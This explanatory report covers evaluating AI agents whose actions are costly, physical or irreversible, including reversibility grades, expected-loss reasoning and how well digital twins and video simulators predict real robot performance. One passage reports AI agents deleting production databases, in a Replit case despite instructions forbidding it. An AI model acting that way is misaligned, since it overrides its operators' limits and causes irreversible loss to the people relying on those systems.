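# Evaluating AI agents whose real-world actions are costly, physical or irreversible

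## Why some actions cannot be tested by trial and error

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, software or machines. Developers usually test an agent by having it attempt the same tasks many times and counting the failures. This works when a failure can be undone, such as a crash on an isolated test computer that the tester can reset, but it works badly when the agent's actions use up materials, move machinery, spend money or change systems that other people depend on. Engineers in robotics, laboratory automation, payments, driverless cars and computing infrastructure have had to find other ways of testing.

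An agent in a biology laboratory might have two jobs. It writes protocols, the step-by-step instructions that a liquid-handling robot follows to move and mix small volumes of fluid. It also orders reagents, the chemicals those protocols use. When a scientist asks for a series of dilutions across a plastic plate with 96 small wells, the agent calculates the volumes, checks the stock, buys what is missing and sends the protocol to the robot. A single task therefore involves hardware, materials and money. Agents for each job already exist. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Google that plans and runs dilutions of this kind on real equipment. Labviva (2026), which sells purchasing software to life-science companies, has announced agents meant to automate buying, from choosing a supplier to payment.

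An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. The laboratory agent observes the scientist's request, the stock list and the state of the robot's deck, and its policy is the trained model plus the software around it. A trial, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task. If the agent succeeds in *k* of *n* trials, its success rate is *k*/*n*.

The measured success rate is only an estimate of the agent's long-run rate, and a confidence interval gives the range of long-run rates that fit the result reasonably well. An agent that succeeds in 18 of 20 trials has a success rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 97%. With 1,800 successes in 2,000 trials, the rate is still 90%, but the interval narrows to roughly 89% to 91%. Running 2,000 trials on a test computer may take an afternoon, but filling 2,000 plates would take much longer.

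### Expensive, physical, irreversible

In *LAP*, a proposed standard for connecting agents to laboratory instruments, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain that instruments differ from software tools because operating an instrument consumes reagents and irreplaceable samples, takes minutes to hours, ties up the machine, and can injure people or destroy equipment. This list includes three different properties, and an action can have any of them without the others.

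Writing a protocol is not costly, physical or irreversible. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) reports a test in which an agent needed 71 seconds and about 20 cents on average to write a protocol for weighing a vial, so a tester could have it write thousands. Moving an empty plate across the robot's deck is physical, but it costs little and the same arm can move the plate back. A calibration that occupies the robot for a day is costly to repeat, though it may leave everything as it was. Paying a supplier takes seconds and moves no object, but the money may be impossible to recover.

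When actions are expensive, evaluators can run only a few trials, so confidence intervals stay wide. When actions are physical, the outcome depends on conditions that the code does not contain. Delley and colleagues point out that an agent can write valid code for something impossible, such as lowering an eight-channel pipette into a trough too narrow for it, or drawing liquid from an empty well. Physical trials also do not repeat exactly. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, drift over time, contamination and sample mix-ups among the hazards of biological experiments.

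Irreversible actions are the hardest to test by trial and error because the tester cannot restore the original conditions between trials, and a failed test causes the damage it was meant to prevent.

### Degrees of reversibility

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into those that change nothing (such as reading a file), those with an exact inverse, those that someone can only compensate for, and those that are irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five levels, with an extra one for recovery that needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort. For actions that change something, four grades are enough for most purposes.

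| Grade | Robots | Laboratories | Payments | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to undo | An arm puts an empty box on the wrong shelf and moves it back | The agent edits a draft protocol and restores the saved version | The agent removes an item from a shopping cart | An engineer switches back a setting that nothing has used yet |
| Undone at a cost | A worker re-sorts a bin of parts that the robot tipped over | A technician spends hours recalibrating an instrument | The buyer cancels an order and pays a fee | Staff restore a database from a backup while the service is down |
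| Compensated but not undone | The robot breaks a cup and its owner buys another | A bad run uses up a reagent and the laboratory buys more | A supplier keeps a mistaken payment but credits it to the next order | Customers receive refunds for an outage |
| Permanent | The robot injures a person | The robot uses up the last of a patient's sample | A settled transfer goes to a fraudster who disappears | The agent deletes the only copy of some data |

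The boundaries between the grades are partly a matter of convention. Zhai and colleagues treat a ticket cancelled for a fee as compensated, though one could equally call it a full undo that costs a fee. Waghmare and Sufi class all changes of physical state as hard to recover from, which fits a spilled reagent better than a misplaced box. *POLAR* (2026), a method for screening agents' tool calls, gives a score of zero to any action that irreversibly consumes something. This rule would treat using up a cheap buffer solution the same as using up the last of a patient's sample.

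An action needs more than an undo command to belong in the top row. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state. Whoever is responsible for the action must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change, so deleting a message after a supplier has read it does not restore the earlier state.

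Restoring even a complete backup can do harm. Waghmare and Sufi tested files in which a legitimate edit followed the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the later edit in all eight cases.

The cost of undoing an action may depend on events that the agent does not control. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent whose every step costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. Suppose the agent places an order and then has to undo it, so that the item is back in the cart. If the item has not shipped, the agent cancels the order, searches for the item again and adds it to the cart, for a total cost of 3. If the item has shipped, the agent has to return it instead of cancelling, which raises the total to 12.

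They call an action *k*-bounded reversible if undoing it costs no more than *k*, whichever outcome occurs. The weak version of the definition counts the lowest-cost route back from each outcome, which gives placing the order a bound of 12. The strong version counts the highest-cost route. Under this version, placing the order has no bound, because the item can become unavailable any number of times as the agent tries to add it again. Adding an item to the cart has a bound of 1 under both versions.

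Similarly, cancelling an order for reagents may cost little at first but a great deal once the refrigerated parcel has left the warehouse. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps ask a human before taking any action that lacks an acceptable strong bound.

Waghmare and Sufi stress that reversibility is different from severity. A hospital that loses its patient records for an afternoon can restore them, but patients may have been harmed in the meantime. Pouring a millilitre of distilled water down the sink is irreversible but harmless.

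### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose the laboratory has to choose between two versions of its agent. Version A fails in 1% of its actions, and each failure wastes a plate worth 20 dollars. Version B fails in only 0.1%, but each failure ruins samples worth 50,000 dollars. The expected loss per action is the probability of a failure multiplied by its cost:

- Version A: 0.01 × 20 = 0.20 dollars
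- Version B: 0.001 × 50,000 = 50 dollars

Version B has a higher success rate than version A, 99.9% against 99%, but on average it loses 250 times as much. A modest test would probably also wrongly make version B look safer. In 200 actions, version A would fail about twice, while version B would have about an 82% chance of finishing without failing. For an agent with several kinds of failure, the average loss is found by multiplying the probability of each kind by its loss and adding the results.

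Version B's average loss of 50 dollars per action can mislead, because each action loses either nothing or 50,000 dollars. A single 50,000-dollar loss might bankrupt a small laboratory, and the chance of at least one over 1,000 actions is about 63%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object to average success rates on similar grounds, since these lump harmless formatting errors together with deleted files. One of their examples is an AI assistant from the software company Replit, which deleted a production database (the live one that a business runs on) despite instructions forbidding it; the company PocketOS lost a database to an agent as well. Rabanser and colleagues measure separately how often an agent breaks a constraint and how bad the violations are, and they combine the two in a safety score:

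$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

Severity is scored as 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. The overall reliability figure excludes this score because averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time but does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

It is right to keep the two separate, but the severity scale is too narrow for losses as unequal as those in the laboratory. If all of version A's failures are minor violations and all of version B's are serious ones, A scores 0.9975 and B scores 0.999, so B looks safer. When someone can estimate the cost of the failures, even roughly, it is better to report that cost.

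An evaluator should report the success rate with its confidence interval, along with the frequency of costly errors, using a definition of "costly" fixed before the test. Irreversible actions need particular attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that they are a small share of what agents do in practice, so an ordinary sample of trials may contain hardly any.

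The report should also give the cost of recovery and the time it takes, measured from when the mistake happened. Kaffes warns in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that people may need hours or days to notice that an agent has gone wrong. By then, a laboratory may have run a week's experiments with the wrong reagent.

The last number is the worst possible loss. It depends on what the agent has the power to do, so evaluators cannot find it by counting failures. If the laboratory agent's purchasing card has a limit of 500 dollars, a mistaken order cannot cost 50,000, however unreliable the agent is.

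The agent's powers also figure in Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025), a report from a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups. Real-time failure detection means automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and either stops the agent or calls in a human. The report ties the need for it to three factors:

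- The stakes are high when an agent can reach sensitive personal data, work in a regulated field or alter critical systems, and low when it schedules meetings or summarises text.
- Reversibility is lacking when the agent starts financial transactions, deletes or overwrites data, or sends messages. Work in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, is reversible.
- Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that picks and chains its own tools, plans at length and remembers earlier sessions can fail in subtler ways than one with a fixed set of tools.

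The laboratory agent scores badly on all three if it chooses its own tools, handles patient samples and pays suppliers. For such cases, Partnership on AI recommends detection before an action, during it and across the whole sequence of steps, because no single control catches everything. It also acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly tuned monitor can send users too many alarms to handle. Its division of actions into reversible and irreversible is coarse, however, because it classes all financial transactions as irreversible, including orders that the buyer can cancel for a small fee.

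### Substitutes for trial and error

The available methods differ in how much they involve the real world. A learned simulator is a model trained on data to predict what an environment would show or return after an action, so it needs no contact with the real world during the test. A digital twin is a simulated copy of one particular machine, room or system, calibrated against measurements of the original. Delley and colleagues use the term only for copies with a lasting two-way link to the original. Their twin of a laboratory robot, for example, tracks how much liquid each well should contain after every run.

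A dry run shows or checks what an action would do without carrying it out. The robot's software might run a protocol on a virtual deck, or a database tool might list the records a command would delete. In shadow mode, the agent receives live inputs while a person or an older system keeps control, and the evaluator compares the two sets of decisions.

The remaining methods have real effects. Evaluators can run a small number of real trials, preferably with cheap materials, as Delley and colleagues did when they used dye and water in place of costly biochemicals. Some of these trials are paired, meaning that evaluators run the same task from the same starting conditions once in simulation and once in reality. In a live trial with capped losses, the agent uses real money and deals with real counterparties, but evaluators limit how much it can lose. In a staged rollout, evaluators expand the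 agent's real authority in steps, and each step depends on the results of the last.

A developer can add human checkpoints to any of these, where a person must approve, correct or stop an action. The developer may then gather the results into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

Results from a simulation are only useful if the policy behaves in much the same way in reality. The difference between the two is the sim-to-real gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish it from the difference between the simulated and the real environment, which they call the reality gap. Their name for the difference in results is the performance gap, and for a policy π they define it as

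$$G = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

where *J* is the score that the policy earns on average in each environment. No simulator matches reality exactly, because friction, sensor noise and contact between objects are too complex to reproduce in full. *G* can be small all the same, if the policy copes well with the differences. It can also be large because the policy has learned to exploit the simulator's errors. The formula ignores the direction of the gap, which matters a good deal for safety: a simulation that makes an agent look worse than it is wastes some effort, and one that makes it look better can put a dangerous agent to work.

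Sometimes a simulation scores an action as a success when it would fail in the real world. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulated robot that is scored as successful for pushing a part in to the correct depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. The laboratory agent could likewise be scored as successful for filling every virtual well on a plate to the right volume, even if the liquids in the real wells have not mixed.

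## Digital twins of robots and how well they predict real performance

A robot's digital twin runs on a physics engine, software that calculates how objects move and collide. In the twin, a policy can attempt a task thousands of times without wearing out a motor or breaking a cup. Researchers run the same policies on the real robot to find out how far to trust the results.

Much of this work follows SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of real robot tasks that Li and colleagues released in 2024. Simulated success tracked real success closely for the policies and tasks they studied. They attributed the remaining disagreement to a visual gap, the difference between rendered images and real camera images, and a control gap, the difference between how the simulated arm and the real arm respond to the same command. Later studies have added a third possible cause, the physical properties of the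 objects.

### Building a twin

Engineers usually start a digital twin with its geometry. For *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*, Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026) filmed a robot's workspace with a handheld camera and turned the video into a Gaussian splat, a cloud of coloured blobs that a computer can render from any viewpoint. A splat has no scale of its own, so they scaled it so that its table top matched the measured size of the real one. They modelled each object from a photograph, using a printed calibration board in the picture to set its scale.

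Each object needs a detailed shape for the cameras and a simpler one, called a collider, for the physics engine. A common way to make the collider is to divide the object into convex pieces, but this can mistakenly fill in the hollow of a bowl or a mug.

AI agents can now do part of this work. In *Agentic RSR* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt 18 scenes from video. All 18 passed a visual check within five rounds of correction, but the average depth error was about 8 centimetres. An error that large at the object itself would make most grasps miss, so engineers still have to measure a scene that looks right.

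The simulated cameras must have the same position, angle and lens as the real ones, because the policy acts on their images. Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Robot-Bench*, compared real and rendered images from matching viewpoints and adjusted the lighting and background until the images matched. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss. Verma and colleagues wrote an automatic check of their settings that rejected six complete sets of simulated trials in which the camera had been at the wrong height, an error that was not apparent from the scores.

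The next step is to set the objects' physical properties. Yu and colleagues weighed their objects and entered the masses into the simulation. Friction is harder to measure, so they adjusted it until simulated objects slid as the real ones did. For soft objects, they tuned the stiffness by comparing how the real and simulated versions deformed. Many twins just use the physics engine's defaults. In the engine that Verma and colleagues used, the defaults give every object the same friction and the density of water, so an empty mug whose collision shape is solid weighs as much as a mug-shaped block of water.

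The simulated arm also has to move like the real one. A typical controller applies a torque to each joint that depends on how far the joint is from its target position *q\** and how fast it is moving:

$$\tau = K_p(q^* - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

The gain $K_p$ sets how hard the joint pulls towards the target, and $K_d$ damps the motion. For X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), engineers recorded a real two-armed robot under human control, replayed the same commands in simulation, and searched for the gains that made the simulated movements match the real ones most closely. Their error measure combined the typical deviation with the 95th percentile, so that occasional large deviations also counted. They held back some recordings to test the result, and got the simulated arms to within millimetres of the real ones. According to the report, the gains that best reproduce a recorded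 movement may not be the best ones for handling objects, where contact forces also act on the arm.

The last step is to check the twin against paired real and simulated trials. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) matched the object positions in each pair by overlaying the outlines of the simulated objects on the real overhead camera's view and placing the real objects inside them. It used the same rules for success in both environments.

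### Measuring agreement

Researchers mostly summarise paired results with three numbers. Let $S_i$ be the simulated success rate of policy *i*, $R_i$ its real success rate, and *N* the number of policies.

The Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how close the points $(S_i, R_i)$ lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i - \bar{S})(R_i - \bar{R})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar{S})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}}$$

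Here $\bar{S}$ and $\bar{R}$ are the averages. The result ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line.

The Spearman rank correlation, *ρ*, is the same calculation applied to the policies' ranks instead of their success rates. If no two policies tie and $d_i$ is the difference between a policy's simulated and real rank, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2 - 1)}$$

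The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which Li and colleagues introduced with SIMPLER, weights each ranking mistake by how much it matters in reality:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i - R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the simulation puts policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the worst such mistake for each policy and averages these over the policies. A value of 0 means the simulation ranks the policies correctly.

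Suppose policies A, B and C have real success rates of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30 and simulated rates of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.50. The simulation wrongly ranks B above A, and their real rates differ by 0.10. The largest ranking error is therefore 0.10 for A, 0.10 for B and 0 for C. The MMRV is the mean of these three errors, 0.20/3, or about 0.067.

For the same three policies, *r* is 0.93 but *ρ* is only 0.5. If B's real rate were 0.35 instead of 0.60, the simulated ranking would still have the same two policies swapped, so *ρ* would stay at 0.5. But MMRV would rise to 0.233, because someone who trusted the simulation would choose a much worse policy.

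None of the three numbers detects a uniform error. If a twin added 20 points to every policy's real success rate, *r* and *ρ* would both be 1 and MMRV would be 0. Only the performance gap, the difference between the simulated and real rates, would show the error.

### Results from real robots

Hickok used the SO-101, a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. The tasks were to put objects in a bin, place one object next to another or between two others, and move an object in a given direction. Four of the five policies were vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Hickok trained them for these tasks only on demonstrations recorded in the twin. The fifth was an agent in which GPT-6.1 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, wrote code to move the arm and used one of the VLAs, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping. Each policy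 attempted 45 layouts in both environments.

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Overstatement (points) | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 | 76% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 | 64% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 | 56% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 | 64% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 | 91% |

The two rankings are identical, so *ρ* is 1 and MMRV is 0. Five policies can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. The order of neighbouring policies is much less certain. On the real robot, π0.5 beat MolmoAct2 by a single trial, 8 successes to 7, and the confidence interval for MMRV runs from 0 to 0.169.

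The twin matched the robot less well on individual trials than on the ranking of policies. Agreement was highest, at 91%, for the weakest policy, which failed most of its trials in both environments. Two independent series of trials with MolmoAct2's success rates would agree about 68% of the time by chance. Across all five policies, the twin and the robot gave different results in 67 pairs of trials, and in 57 of those the policy succeeded in the twin and failed on the robot.

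One reason for the gap between simulated and real results was that the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so it was easier to knock out of place. A trial failed if the bin moved more than half an inch. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in nine of nine simulated trials but only three of nine real ones. Five of the agent's 16 real failures also came from knocking the bin. Hickok attributes the low real success on these tasks largely to this difference in mass, which weighing the bin could have revealed.

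The bin does not account for the whole gap. On the three kinds of task without a bin, the five policies together succeeded in 49% of simulated trials and 32% of real ones. Hickok also mentions that many of the larger objects in the twin were 0.7 to 0.9 times their real size.

Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, got less encouraging results from a larger comparison. They tested five VLAs on nine tabletop tasks in three existing simulators and on a real arm, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. They varied the appearance of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects themselves, and compared the simulated and real rankings for each kind of change. These are the averages:

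| Simulator | Spearman *ρ* | Pearson *r* | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after light fine-tuning | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.015 |

SIMPLER does not test unfamiliar objects, so its average leaves them out. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of change. VLA-Arena reproduced the real ranking perfectly when the wording changed (*ρ* = 1), but its ranking did not correlate with the real one when the appearance changed (*ρ* = 0). With five policies, swapping two that are adjacent in the ranking lowers *ρ* from 1 to 0.9, and each policy had at most 45 real trials for each kind of change. The difference between 0.575 and 0.70 therefore deserves little weight. SIMPLER's weak result matters more, because the simulator had agreed well with reality on its original policies and tasks,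 and this shows that good agreement in one setting is poor evidence of agreement in another.

Wang and colleagues also compared which changes made policies fail in each simulator and on the real arm. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most, followed by changes of layout, while new wording and a new appearance had less effect. Of the three simulators, only REALM reproduced this pattern. In VLA-Arena, changes of layout had by far the largest effect, so a developer who relied on it might have spent months working on layout when unfamiliar objects were the bigger problem.

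The last row of the table shows the effect of light fine-tuning, in which each policy trains briefly on a small amount of simulator data before the test. A policy that has never been trained on rendered images may fail because they are unlike its training data, and light fine-tuning partly corrects this. Too much fine-tuning teaches the policy fixed movements that hide how well it handles anything new. Fine-tuning also changes the policy, so a developer who fine-tunes a copy for the simulator and deploys the original has tested a slightly different policy from the one in use.

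Verma and colleagues tested how much a twin's quality matters by building two simulations of the same robot's workspace. One used measured scale, estimated masses and friction, and carefully chosen colliders. The other followed a common open-source recipe, with sizes judged by eye and default physics. Two policies attempted five tasks in both simulations, and an outside company, Robocurve, ran and graded the real trials. Across the ten combinations of task and policy, simulated and real scores correlated at *r* = 0.90 for the careful version and 0.51 for the default one, with average differences of 7.0 and 17.5 points.

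The second comparison is stronger evidence because the reduction in average error is clearly greater than zero, whereas Verma and colleagues acknowledge that ten combinations are too few to separate the two correlations statistically. They also had an interest in the outcome, since the careful version came from their own software and their employer paid for the real trials. Because the two versions differed in geometry, physics and background, engineers cannot tell from the experiment which of these to improve first.

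Yu and colleagues tested a single model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 16 household tasks, with three trials of each in simulation and three on a real two-armed robot. It succeeded in 20 of 48 simulated trials and 22 of 48 real ones. The number of successes in simulation matched the number on the real robot for ten tasks and differed by one for the other six.

Three trials per task are weak evidence for this apparently close agreement. When a model fails all three, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0 to 56%. If a task had a true success rate of 20% in simulation and 50% in reality, the two counts would still differ by no more than one about two-thirds of the time. Seven of the ten identical results were on tasks that the model failed every time in both environments, such as unscrewing a bottle cap. These failures suggest that the tasks are too hard for the model, but they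 are a weak test of the simulation because a crude simulator could produce the same zeros. Yu and colleagues call the correspondence descriptive and leave open whether it holds for other models.

Some of the remaining differences came from the scoring. In one task the robot had to line up a charger with a socket. People judged the real trials by eye and stopped them once the alignment looked adequate, while the simulator applied a fixed geometric tolerance. In the simulated trial that failed, the model kept correcting the alignment until it ran out of permitted calls.

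### Contact, soft materials, fluids and time

X2Real compared simulated and real results for one policy on eight tasks. Its correlations therefore measure how well simulation predicts which tasks are hard for that policy, and don't test whether simulation can identify the best policy. On five general tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was *r* = 0.96. With three added tasks that need precision, such as sliding a ring onto a rod, *r* fell to 0.74.

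Even where success rates were similar, the policy could behave differently in simulation than on the real robot. It put a spoon in a bowl in every real trial and in 80% of simulated ones. On the real robot it picked up the spoon on the first try, but in an example from the simulation it needed about ten tries. It placed a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials and in none of the simulated ones. After a failed attempt, the legs of the simulated glasses could fold, which left the policy in a situation it had never encountered.

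Here the simulation underestimated real performance, whereas Hickok's overestimated it. The difference is probably due to training. Hickok's VLAs learned the tasks in the twin and were then tested in reality, while the X2Real policy learned only from real demonstrations and was then tested in a simulator. Hickok advises treating simulated success rates as an upper bound on real ones, but the result with the glasses shows that this doesn't always hold.

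Digital twins predict precision tasks least well because contact magnifies small errors. A physics engine advances in short steps, 240 per second in Hickok's twin, and at each step it calculates which colliders touch and the resulting forces. If a simulated finger is a millimetre out of place or the friction is slightly too low, the object slips from the grip, which changes the rest of the run. Such errors matter less when a robot drops a block into a wide basket than when it threads a ring onto a rod.

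Soft materials add many more unknowns because they can bend or compress differently at every point, whereas a rigid block can be modelled with one mass and a few surface properties. In a rope-routing experiment cited by Verma and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues replaced stiffness values fitted separately along the rope with a single value, and MMRV rose from 0.174 to 0.248. Yu and colleagues modelled an orange and a piece of jelly as meshes of small elastic elements, but they checked the deformation only by looking at images. The robot never completed the jelly task in either environment, so its results cannot confirm that the simulated jelly was accurate.

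Fluids are harder still, because a liquid has no fixed shape and can splash, drip or cling to a surface. None of these studies compares a simulated liquid with a real one on a robot. In the closest task, GPT-6 Astra poured marbles from one cup into another and succeeded every time, both in simulation and in reality, but marbles do not wet the cup or leave drops behind. There is therefore little evidence yet that success at pouring or pipetting in simulation predicts success in reality, which matters for digital twins of laboratory robots.

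Elapsed time is easier to simulate, but evaluators often leave it out. A language model may need many seconds to choose its next movement, and evaluators usually pause the simulator until it does. GPT-6 Astra took more than 30 seconds for each decision in X2Real. One X2Real task involves picking up and placing an object on a turntable, which also stops when the simulator is paused.

Hickok counted only the time in which the arm was moving, both in the twin and on the real robot, and the real arm held still while GPT-6.1 Sol was thinking. This makes the comparison between the twin and the robot fair, but neither result would apply to settings that change while the agent thinks, such as a conveyor belt or a kitchen with people in it. The agent's real trials lasted a median of 197 seconds, compared with 38 for Galaxea 0.5 alone.

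Simulated tests can also overstate real performance by allowing more attempts than a real robot would get. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes simulated tests in which the model could take up to ten times the usual number of steps. Its success on one benchmark, RoboDojo, roughly tripled because it could notice a mistake and try again. On real robots, safety rules, mechanical limits and the need to act in time largely prevented such retries. The paper proposes tests in which time keeps passing while the model deliberates. In a prototype, the model's observations were sometimes out of date by the time it acted on them.

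### Predicting harm

A policy can complete a task and still knock over a glass. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote formal safety rules for 200 simulated household tasks and used software to check every step of every trial against them. Policies fine-tuned on the team's demonstrations broke a rule in 6% to 21% of successful trials.

They then compared three of the policies in simulation and on a real Franka arm. One task involved a cluttered table and the other a drawer with an object in its path. They tested each task in its original form and with the target object's appearance or the objects' positions changed. This made twelve combinations of policy and task version, each with 30 simulated and 30 real trials. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for safe success, which means completing the task without breaking a rule. For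 the rate of violations it was 0.09, which is practically no relationship.

Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer, though not how unsafe it is. This is true only if "safer" means more likely to finish the task safely. The three policies ranked in the same order on that measure in all four settings, but the measure depends heavily on whether a policy can do the task at all. For violations alone, one policy had fewer than another in six of the simulated comparisons, and the real trials confirmed only two.

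The counts show how misleading this could be:

| Trials that broke a rule, out of 90 | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter, original scene | 0 | 4 |
| Clutter, changed objects or positions | 0 | 53 |
| Drawer, original scene | 27 | 29 |
| Drawer, changed objects or positions | 19 | 37 |

In the changed clutter scenes, policies that broke no rules in simulation broke a rule in more than half of their real trials. In the changed drawer scenes, the policies' ranking by violations in simulation was the exact reverse of their ranking in reality. π0.5 had the fewest violations in simulation (4 in 30) but the most in reality (19), while GR00T N1.6 had the most in simulation (9) but the fewest in reality (4).

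The simulator may not have caused all of this. The real scenes were only approximate copies, and a human operator judged the real violations while software judged the simulated ones. But many evaluations outside the laboratory would have the same weaknesses. The types of accident seen in simulation also occurred in reality. GR00T N1.6, for example, knocked over the object in front of the drawer in both. A twin can therefore help engineers discover what might go wrong, even when it cannot predict how often it will happen.

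### Whether a correct ranking is enough

Some researchers argue that a digital twin does not need to predict success rates accurately as long as it ranks policies correctly. Hickok takes roughly this view, holding that the twin's comparisons between policies carry over to the real robot but its absolute success rates do not.

A developer with five candidate policies and little time on the robot could reasonably use Hickok's twin to discard the weakest and save the real trials for the best two. Misranking two nearly equal policies would matter little, so MMRV is a better guide here than *ρ*. This approach only suits a choice based on success. If the developer wants the policy that does the least damage, the ManiGuard results give no reason to trust the simulated order.

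A correct ranking is not enough to decide whether to deploy a policy, because the best of five may still be unfit for use. Suppose a warehouse requires a robot to succeed at least 80% of the time. In Hickok's twin, the GPT-6.1 Sol agent passes with 84%. On the real arm, it fails, having succeeded in 64% of trials (95% confidence interval about 50% to 77%). The twin ranked the policies perfectly, but a warehouse relying on it would still have accepted an agent that fell short of its requirement. A rank also can't be used to calculate expected loss, which depends on the probability of each costly failure.

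The error varies by policy, so subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated result does not solve the problem either. Hickok's twin overstated success by 21 points on average. Subtracting 21 points from each policy's simulated success rate would predict a real rate of 35% for GR00T N1.7, which achieved 24%, and about 4% for MolmoAct2, which achieved 16%. A developer who needs the real rate for a particular policy has to run it on the real robot, if only often enough to correct the simulated figure.

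## Simulators learned from data, and agents that notice they are being tested

Engineers who build a digital twin have to measure the objects in it, and they still struggle to model liquids and soft materials. A learned simulator avoids much of this work by learning from records of past actions and their results. For robots it is usually a video model, often called a world model, which predicts what the cameras would show after each movement. For software agents it is a language model that generates the output a tool would return.

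### Video models as robot simulators

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that Google DeepMind built by further training Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, on recordings of robots at work. The simulator takes images of a scene and a sequence of planned robot poses, and generates the video that the cameras would record if the robot moved through those poses. The robot has two arms and four cameras, one above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist. The model generates all four views together as one tiled picture, which helps keep them consistent.

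A simulated trial starts from real camera images and an instruction. The policy plans its movements up to a second ahead, the video model generates the resulting frames, and the policy plans again from those frames as if they came from the cameras. The trial ends after 8 seconds, and a person watches the video and marks it a success or failure.

The team tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They ran 80 combinations of scene and instruction both in the simulator and on real robots. Some of the instructions had typing errors or were in another language. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and simulated success correlated strongly with real success, but the simulated success rates were lower than the real ones.

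To test unfamiliar conditions, the team used an image-editing model to change the overhead view and another version of Veo 2 to generate matching views for the other three cameras. The edits added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. The team then built the same scenes physically and ran trials in them, which brought the total to more than 1,600 real trials.

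For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that soft toys would hurt performance the least, the cloth more, and unfamiliar objects the most. The Pearson correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV 0.06, though both are based on only a handful of conditions. The videos also helped explain the failures. For example, when instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy moved toward a more familiar banana.

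The same method let the team look for unsafe behaviour without endangering anyone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, kept only the proposed scenes that contained a hazard, left some ambiguity about what to do, and required understanding both the picture and the instruction. In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block that the robot was told to grab quickly, and the simulated gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. When the team repeated these scenes with real props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

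These examples show that a video model can find real hazards before anyone has been exposed to them, but how many it misses is unknown because the team does not report how many hazards appeared only in the simulator or only on the robot.

Errors in the generated video may explain why the simulator underestimated success. Choromanski and colleagues found that it had trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out that pass/fail scoring attributes such errors to the policy. If a robot picks up the right object and the object then vanishes from the video, the trial counts as a failure.

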